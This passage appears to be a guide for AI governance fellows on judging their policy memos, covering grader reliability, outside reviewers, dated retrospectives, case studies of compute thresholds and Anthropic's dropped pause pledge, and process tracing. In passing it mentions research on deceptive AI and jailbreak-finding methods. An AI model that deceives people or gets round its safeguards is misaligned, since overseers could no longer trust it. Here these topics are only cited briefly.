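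Even careful reviewers can disagree. Cortes and Lawrence split each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general strictness, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Once strictness was removed, about half the remaining variation came from shared quality and about half from individual opinion. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) makes a similar point about grant reviewers, who consider many qualities and can reasonably weigh them differently. Two readers of a memo may agree that it is politically realistic and legally loose, but disagree about which matters more.

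These figures put the MATS correlations in perspective, because noise in two measures limits how closely they can match:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If plan graders are as reliable as journal reviewers (0.34) and mentors are as reliable as managers' supervisors (0.57), even a perfect underlying match would produce a correlation of only 0.44. The observed 0.23 would then correspond to a true correlation of about 0.5, and the observed 0.06 to about 0.14. These are rough estimates because both reliabilities come from other settings. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found, in reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, that when one reviewer preferred one of two papers, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. Plan grades and mentors' ratings in cohort 7 agreed nearly as often, at 58%.

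More graders help. If one grader's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* independent graders has a reliability of

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If one grader's score has a reliability of 0.34, the average of three graders' scores reaches 0.61 and the average of ten reaches 0.84. A mentee with a single grade should therefore allow for a lot of luck. If plan grades have a standard deviation of ten points, one grader's score is typically off by about eight, so the mentee has little reason to celebrate a 78 or despair over a 72. A fellowship could have two people grade every plan independently and publish how well they agree, which would take perhaps an hour per fellow. It wouldn't need duplicate committees, since *The Review Lottery* (2026) reproduced the disagreement rate of the 2021 experiment by simulating committees of three from ordinary conference reviews.

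### What comments changed

A grade reduces a reader's opinion to one number, and mentees usually find the comments more useful. One lawyer has described how feedback shaped a nine-week project at a London fellowship on AI companies' liability for harm. In the first three weeks, the lawyer sent experts an outline that took 15 to 20 minutes to read, then went through their comments with a mentor to choose a question narrow enough to answer. Later, other fellows read drafts and pointed out where a non-lawyer got lost. The research manager didn't know the subject but could tell when the project was drifting.

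A researcher who wrote a doctorate in AI governance while working at the Future of Humanity Institute tells a similar story about choosing topics. At a meeting, the researcher mentioned that people were defending the release of AI models with an argument borrowed from computer security, and that the argument might not fit AI. A colleague called the point interesting and original. The researcher dropped other work to pursue it, and theid​ea led to a conference paper that became their most successful.

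During a MATS pilot, a research manager met weekly with each of one mentor's fellows and wrote notes for the mentor on their progress and obstacles. The mentor told Rocket and colleagues that these notes provided almost all the value of his individual check-ins. Some fellows, though, got little from their mentors. One said that a mentor knew the project only at a high level, and that another fellow and the research manager had made up for this.

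People with a good story to tell are more likely to write it down, and none of these accounts includes a comparison with what would have happened without the comments. In each, feedback changed the topic, the scope or the wording, but no comment led anyone to reverse a recommendation.

### Readers as customers

Drawing on this experience, the same doctoral researcher advises beginners to treat research like a start-up's product and experienced people in the field as its customers. In the researcher's view, most beginners' ideas are bad, and beginners can't tell which. They should therefore write down at least ten project ideas and ask a senior person to pick the best few, because ranking forces a choice and people usually respond to a single idea with polite interest. The researcher also advises beginners to look for questions that make a reader curious, test a rough version early and change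 direction quickly. They should work where they can get good supervision and choose questions narrow enough to become expert in.

Asking a senior reader first can save a mentee from wasting a summer, because the reader often knows that somebody answered the question in 2021, or that the agency has no power to do what the mentee proposes. The researcher also gives a counterexample, which suggests that readers may not know what they want until they see it. Colleagues were lukewarm about an early idea for controlling access to AI models, but became excited when they saw the draft the researcher had written anyway.

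Critics of the advice replied that it describes how to get senior researchers' attention, and that some of the best work by young AI safety researchers began with their own curiosity. One critic drew a comparison with physics, arguing that decades of students lost interest in the foundations of quantum mechanics because their teachers told them to get on with calculating. A defender answered that beginners usually lack knowledge that intuition can't replace, and guessed that most doctoral students in AI would come to judge their first ideas much worse than their later ones.

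The dispute is about how much to trust that later judgment. A student will look back on her early ideas as naive whether she has learned more or merely absorbed her supervisors' taste, and asking her won't reveal which happened. The critic made this point about the physicists, most of whom would have endorsed their training.

Demand is good evidence of whether anyone will read a mentee's memo, but weak evidence of whether the memo is sound, because readers can be eager for a conclusion that is convenient or already popular. She can let their interest guide her choice of question without letting it influence her answer.

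### When all the readers know each other

The larger objection is that the customers may share the same mistakes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which a few funders support many of the organisations, colleagues live and socialise together, and much research never goes to outside reviewers. It argues that people in such a group may mistake groupthink for truth. It cites researchers who compare some studies of deceptive AI with ape-language research 50 years ago, in which scientists who wanted to find language saw more of it than was there. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest in the field. The article is mostly about technical research, but MATS and other training programmes draw on the same donors, and the alumni who graded MATS's research plans had been through the programme themselves.

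Extra graders, like extra critics, can't correct a mistake they all share. Suppose each reader's error has a part of their own, with variance 1, and a part common to the whole field, with variance 0.5. The average of *k* readers then has an error variance of

0.5 + 1/*k*

That is 1.5 for one reader, 0.83 for three and 0.6 for ten, and it never falls below 0.5. The shared error also makes readers agree more, so a fellowship that measures only agreement will mistake that error for reliability. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both accept papers by the number of references, and so agree perfectly while making the same mistakes.

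Readers from outside the field are the remedy here too. Transformer explains that AI safety researchers often don't seek outside review because even fast conferences take about three months and computer science reviewers are overworked. But a mentee can find outside readers without going through a journal. A retired aviation regulator or a lawyer who defends companies against reporting fines could read eight pages in half an hour, and neither depends on the same funders or friends as people in the field.

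A fellowship could also test for shared blind spots by asking three readers from the field and three from outside it to rank the same 40 anonymized memos. If the rankings correlate at 0.5 within each group but only 0.1 between the groups, the two groups are judging by different standards or different beliefs. The fellowship can then look for blind spots in the memos they disagree on most.

The outsiders won't always be right. One may mark a memo down because he thinks a reporting duty would cover every small firm that uses a chatbot, and the mentee can settle that by adding a sentence about the duty's scope. But if he marks it down because companies in his industry learned to classify serious incidents as minor ones, the objection is worth checking, and the mentee should ask why none of the insiders raised it.

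## Looking back on recommendations and their influence

Even an experienced, independent reviewer, such as a retired regulator, can only guess what a reporting law will do. A retrospective held after some results are in replaces part of that guess with evidence, but everyone taking part knows what happened. They may judge a recommendation by how it turned out (outcome bias) or think the result was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias). A mentee can limit both biases by deciding, before there are any results, what she will look at.

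### One page, written in advance

She needs about an hour, in the week she hands in her memo. She dates the page, sends her mentor a copy and doesn't edit it afterwards. For the memo on incident reporting, it might read:

| Entry | What she writes in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | The legislature should make developers of the most capable models report serious incidents to a state agency, including incidents during testing |
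| Mechanism | Companies report, the agency's engineers spot a pattern, and the agency warns other developers, who fix the same weakness |
| Early signs | In the law's first year, at least ten reports and one warning to other developers |
| Probabilities | 25% that her state passes such a law by the end of 2028; if it does, 50% that the agency issues a warning in the first year |
| What would count against it | Journalists or outside researchers, not companies, discover most of the serious incidents |
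| Best alternative | Voluntary reporting to an industry body |

Specifying the mechanism takes the most thought, but without it she could credit the law with any later good news. If incidents fall but the agency never warned anybody, the law probably didn't work the way she expected. Her probabilities also imply a 12.5% chance that the law passes in time and produces a warning in its first year, which might be useful to readers of the memo.

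An opponent of the law can tell her whether it could actually fail her test.

AI companies have begun to write down some goals in this way. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a goal the company set on 19 February 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. Anthropic wanted an internal method for finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It named the comparison it would make and announced on 19 October that it had met the goal. A mentee could copy this format but state their confidence as a probability, because nobody can score Anthropic's "moderate", and ask someone else to judge the result, which Anthropic judged itself.

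### Three separate verdicts

Suppose her state passes the law and the first report arrives in 2029. The mentor should first check whether the reasoning was sound, while he can still find a reader who hasn't heard the result. He can give that reader the memo and the page from 2026 and ask them to grade the reasoning. If the law is famous, he may not find such a reader. He can then ask someone to explain, using only material from before August 2026, why the law was bound to succeed and why it was bound to fail. If both are easy to explain, the outcome was less foreseeable than it now seems.

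He judges whether her recommendation was adopted by comparing its text with the law's. If the legislature passed a reporting duty but removed the clause on testing, it adopted her general idea without the part that would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face. He estimates the law's effect as a range and writes down the assumption behind each end. For example, the law may have prevented between zero and eight serious incidents, depending on whether companies would have tightened security anyway.

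He then returns to whether the memo's recommendation was sound and lists whatever surprised them. For each surprise, he looks for a source from before the memo's date that would have let her anticipate it, such as a 2026 agency budget with no money for engineers. This takes longer than a debrief after a meeting, but most of the work is checking dates.

He shouldn't average the three verdicts, since that would hide what she needs to learn.

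### Reporting duties triggered by computing power

A mentee in the summer of 2023 might have recommended that developers report to the government whenever they train a model with more than a set amount of computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced this requirement on 30 October 2023. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) during training, and lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, security and safety test results.

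President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. By then the EU had written a lower threshold into its AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. California's SB 1047 used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a training cost of more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which became law a year later, kept the 10²⁶ threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million.

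A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The model was therefore above the European threshold and below the American one.

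The case for a compute threshold in 2023 was largely practical. Developers can estimate the number before training starts, and models trained with more computing power had generally been more capable. Training at that scale is also too expensive for universities and small firms, so the reporting duty doesn't affect them. The main objection was that the number measures how much computing goes into a model, not how dangerous the model is. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law about the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. Supporters could answer that a rough filter is enough for a reporting duty, because it only determines which developers the government questions.

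Later developments have supported both sides. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in 2026, which is below even the European threshold. Developers also improve models after initial training and let them reason for longer when answering questions. SB 53 counts the computing power used in later training, but not in answering questions. On the other hand, the leading developers have kept scaling up their training, so a fixed threshold still covers them.

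The mentee of 2023 would find that governments adopted her idea several times and that one of them reversed it. The effect is mostly unknown because the order sent companies' reports to officials, not to the public. The revocation is relevant to her choice of an executive order but isn't evidence against the threshold, since a new president could have revoked the order whatever its threshold. She knew in 2023 that there would be an election within about a year and that any president can cancel a predecessor's orders. If she recommended an order as a quick first step while Congress worked on a law, she took a known risk, and her memo was incomplete if it didn't mention that risk.

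She also shouldn't blame the threshold for the gap in SB 53 that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, which concerned models still in testing.

Reasonable reviewers would still disagree about the threshold. One might see its reuse in SB 53 as a sign that it works, while another might suspect that legislators copied it from the order because it was already there. Someone who mainly fears small, specialised models will think the threshold was a mistake from the start, while someone who wants an easy way to list companies to question will accept that it misses some. They could settle part of the argument by agreeing now to count, in 2029, what share of serious incidents involved models below the threshold. A share of 5% would favour the threshold, while 50% would make it hard to defend.

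### The pledge to pause

The pledge to pause is better documented, because the people who proposed it published their hopes and fears in advance. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. A company would say which capabilities it could handle safely with its current protections and commit to pausing if a model exceeded those capabilities. METR expected this to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only if tests found danger.

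Anthropic (2023) had adopted the first such policy a week earlier, committing to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't meet its own safety requirements. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post by an Anthropic employee, argued that such policies gave pause advocates the concrete proposal they lacked.

In February 2026, 29 months after making the pledge, Anthropic dropped it. Anthropic (2026) published a review of what had and hadn't worked. So did Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led the rewriting at Anthropic, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, reviewed the change from outside, as researchers at GovAI. Their accounts make it possible to check METR's expectations one at a time:

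| What METR hoped for or feared in 2023 | What had happened by early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Within months, more than one developer adopts a reasonably strong policy | OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon adopted broadly similar ones, according to Anthropic; Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic |
| Developers learn by following their own policies | Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025 |
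| The policies become a starting point for regulation | California, New York and the EU require published safety frameworks, but Karnofsky sees no law close to requiring a pause |
| Tests might fail to give reliable early warning | Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold |
| Cautious developers slow down while others rush ahead | Anthropic gave this danger as a reason for dropping the pledge |

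Most of the early signs were good, but the pledge didn't last. A mentee who had recommended it could learn that the signs she chose tested only whether companies would write policies, which is easy. She had no sign for whether a company would keep its promise when doing so required a sacrifice, such as a developer holding back a finished model for a month because a safeguard wasn't ready.

She could also learn which step of her mechanism failed. METR's plan relied on tests to show when a model became dangerous and to persuade others to act. But Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

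The pledge also gave the company a reason not to conclude that its models were dangerous. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have meant a pause or a severe slowdown. Karnofsky writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. Anyone who recommends a penalty triggered by a test should ask who runs the test. The mentee's reporting law has the same weakness if companies decide what counts as serious.

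The policy seems to have worked where its goal was achievable. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks about chemical and biological weapons without something very like the policy. Many departments had to cooperate, and a public commitment gave them a reason to. The policy produced little urgency about protecting a model from theft by a well-resourced state, which looked impossible in the time available. Karnofsky compares this to running a five-kilometre race, where he runs faster if he aims for his personal record than if he aims for the world record.

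The danger that others would rush ahead was already known in 2023, when METR devoted a section to it and suggested an escape clause. Around the same time, the GovAI paper *Coordinated Pausing* examined how developers could pause together. A researcher who urged one company that autumn to pledge alone, without saying what it should do if its rivals carried on, ignored a published objection. The recommendation would have been much sounder if the researcher had given a real pause a 20% chance and recommended the pledge mainly for the safeguards it would encourage.

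Reviewers disagree about what Anthropic had promised. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal and that the company always kept the right to revise its policy, though he accepts that it gave the impression of a stronger commitment. But Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, from 2023, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's post recalls employees saying, in almost every conversation on the subject, that people should hold the company to that commitment. The 2023 policy also stated that danger from other companies' models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, and a later version widened that exception.

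They also disagree about whether dropping the pledge was right. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger TheZvi writes that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its word. Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep. They also value Anthropic's new risk reports, but worry that other companies will weaken their commitments without publishing anything in return.

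Karnofsky probably knows more about this history than any of the critics. He also helped design both policies, works for the company, and disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he was married to its president. A retrospective needs accounts from people like him, but somebody else should draw the conclusions.

Hindsight is a problem for critics too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, claimed after the change that he had been right to call the policy empty. A reader of the LessWrong copy of TheZvi's article wanted to give him credit but asked where he had said so in advance. Yudkowsky may well have done so, and a dated prediction would have answered the question quickly.

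The verdict also depends on when the reviewer looks. In late November 2026, nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the training delay was proactive, not a response to a particular danger. A mentee who had finished her retrospective in March would have concluded that companies abandon expensive promises. By December she would have to explain why Anthropic accepted an expensive delay that no promise required. The old policy may have left useful habits, or the summer's break-ins may have mattered more than any policy. She should fix her review dates in advance, perhaps after one, three and five years, so that she doesn't stop when the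 result suits her.

### Judging advocates instead of campaigns

Neither case shows whether any single memo made a difference. People who fund advocacy were struggling with the same problem before AI governance existed. *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two large American campaigns. Supporters of health care reform worked for decades, spent hundreds of millions of dollars, won over some likely opponents and gave presidential candidates a workable plan. Congress passed the reform in 2010. Supporters of a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits worked for more than a decade and had business allies, a single agreed strategy and the backing of a former vice president with an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor.

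Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. Someone who studied only the health campaign would have credited its success to tactics that the climate campaign, for the most part, also used. They therefore advise funders to judge a whole set of grants over the longest feasible period and to check whether reforms last. Airline deregulation lasted, while the 1986 tax reform was gradually undone. They also suggest judging advocates rather than single campaigns, by asking whether an organisation adapts when its tactics fail and whether others in its field listen to it.

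In a later interview, Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers and a spin every day. Taken literally, an advocate who is ready every day for ten years has about a 17% chance of success:

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)³⁶⁵⁰ ≈ 0.17

Five of six equally good advocates would have nothing to show after a decade. Teles adds that a group whose bill passes may have had a terrible strategy and got lucky. He and Schmitt still support some kinds of evaluation. Teles recommends routine after-action reports like those armies write, and Schmitt tells funders to investigate what they really want to know instead of justifying what they already think.

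For a mentor, this is an argument for looking at several pieces of a mentee's work over some years, including how she changed course when an idea failed. That approach helps less during a three-month fellowship. Teles and Schmitt also rely heavily on the evaluator's trained judgment, which they compare to that of a good intelligence analyst. The Canadian analysts who forecast so well were predicting events that somebody could later check, but an evaluator who decides that an organisation is influential may never learn whether she was right. Teles and Schmitt acknowledge that rivals judge each other too harshly, that friends are too generous and that all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance.

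Think tanks haven't found a better way to measure their influence. Sarah Bressan and Wade Hoxtell of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin interviewed representatives of 16 think tanks around the world for *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (2023). None claimed to have a measurement system they found useful across the board, and most doubted the value of at least some of the numbers they collected. Typical indicators, such as publications, citations and website visits, are weak evidence of whether a policy changed. The sample was small and left out government think tanks and those in autocracies, but it included large, well-funded organisations such as Brookings and Carnegie.

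A fellowship that counts reports and events can also miss successes. In *What is Think Tank impact?*, Moss describes how several organisations worked for years to end the World Bank's ban on funding nuclear power. They succeeded without publishing any reports or holding any public events.

### Tracing one memo

A mentee who wants to know whether her memo changed a bill can use process tracing. She works out what traces each explanation would have left, such as drafts, dates and wording, and then checks which exist. Many researchers weigh this evidence in words, but using numbers makes the reasoning easier to check.

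Suppose a legislator in her state introduces a bill in 2027, and she starts with a probability of 0.2 that her memo changed it. She finds a sentence in the bill that matches one in her memo. She thinks the chance of finding such a match is 0.6 if the memo changed the bill and 0.1 if it didn't. Bayes' rule gives:

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

A search is informative only if either result is possible. If she had found no match, the probability would have fallen to 0.1.

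The result depends heavily on the chance of a match without her influence. If she and the bill's drafters both borrowed from California's law, that chance might be 0.5, and the match would raise the probability only to 0.23. She should look for wording of her own, such as her clause on models in testing, and choose the sentence before she reads the bill. If she compares 20 sentences, each with a 10% chance of matching by coincidence, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one coincidental match.

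Other kinds of evidence work differently:

| Evidence | Chance if the memo changed the bill | Chance if it didn't | Probability if she finds it | Probability if she doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence first appears in a draft written after her memo arrived | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.01 |
| An email in which the drafter says he took the clause from her memo | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.96 | 0.18 |

Each row starts again from 0.2. Researchers call the check on dates a hoop test, because her explanation must pass it to survive but gains little by passing. The email would be a smoking gun, which would nearly prove her influence, but such evidence seldom exists, so she shouldn't be discouraged if she can't find it. To combine several pieces of evidence, she has to ask how likely each is given the ones she already has, since two aides who heard the same story from the same colleague, for example,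 count as only one witness.

Testimony is also evidence of influence. In *Say it with confidence* (On Think Tanks, 2025), ministers, researchers and others interviewed about a health research alliance at the World Health Organization said that certain policies and careers would not have developed as they did without its support. The article argues that evaluators should accept such accounts when they come from varied and well-informed insiders. The interviewees saw events that no outsider saw, but some had also benefited from the alliance's grants and contacts.

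How she asks also matters. If she asks a legislator's aide whether her memo helped, a polite aide will probably say yes. If the chance of a yes is 0.8 when the memo helped and 0.5 when it didn't, his yes raises the probability that it helped from 0.2 to only 0.29. If she instead asks where the clause came from, the chance that he names her memo without prompting might be 0.4 if it helped and 0.02 if it didn't. Naming it would then raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.83.

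People may also give a reason because they know somebody wants to hear it. Amodei asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. TheZvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite such a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about why people take jobs.

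All the probabilities in these examples are the mentee's guesses, and she hopes the answer is yes. A sceptical colleague who starts at 0.05 would move only to 0.24 after seeing the matching sentence. If they both write down their probabilities before the search, they can at least see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how often memos matter.

### What officials can teach

Some people in the field would tell her to spend less time on such calculations and more with the people who make decisions. In 2025, an advocate in Washington made the related argument that many AI governance researchers should switch to advocacy. The advocate used job titles and public websites to count about 200 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States and 56 advocates. The count is rough and the list behind it is private. The advocate also had a stake in the conclusion, because most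 of the field's large donors had declined to fund the advocate's organisation.

The argument is mainly about getting laws passed, but part of it is about learning. Someone who explains the same bill to one office after another can see from people's faces which explanation works and improve it, while a researcher who visits a few times a year can't. Meetings also reveal gaps that a researcher wouldn't think to fill. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The advocate suggests that researchers ask themselves which officials they have talked to this month, and whether any of them changed their mind or promised to do something.

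Seeing whether officials adopt her memos gives a mentee the quick, clear feedback she otherwise lacks, but it mostly teaches her how to persuade. Suppose half of all memos are sound and half reach conclusions that officials welcome, and that sound memos are no more likely than others to be welcome. Officials adopt 40% of the welcome memos and 5% of the unwelcome ones, or 22.5% overall. A mentee who learned to write only welcome memos would raise her adoption rate to 40% without making her work any sounder.

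It could even become less sound. If 40% of the welcome memos are sound, compared with 60% of the unwelcome ones, then about 42% of the adopted memos are sound, compared with half of all memos. Nobody knows the real figures, but an official may well prefer a policy that costs little and offends nobody, and such a policy may also do little.

The same advocate argues that whether a policy passes depends more on the news and the strength of the coalition behind it than on its exact quality. If so, that is a good reason both to hire more advocates and to avoid judging the quality of a recommendation by whether it was adopted.

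Officials can still tell a researcher a lot about whether her recommendation is sound if she asks for more than a yes or no. She can record two kinds of objection separately. If an official says that the agency has no engineers to read the reports, he has found a flaw in the plan, and she can change the recommendation to address it. If he says that the committee chair will never accept it, she has learned something about the chair, which she can use to decide when to send the recommendation and to whom.
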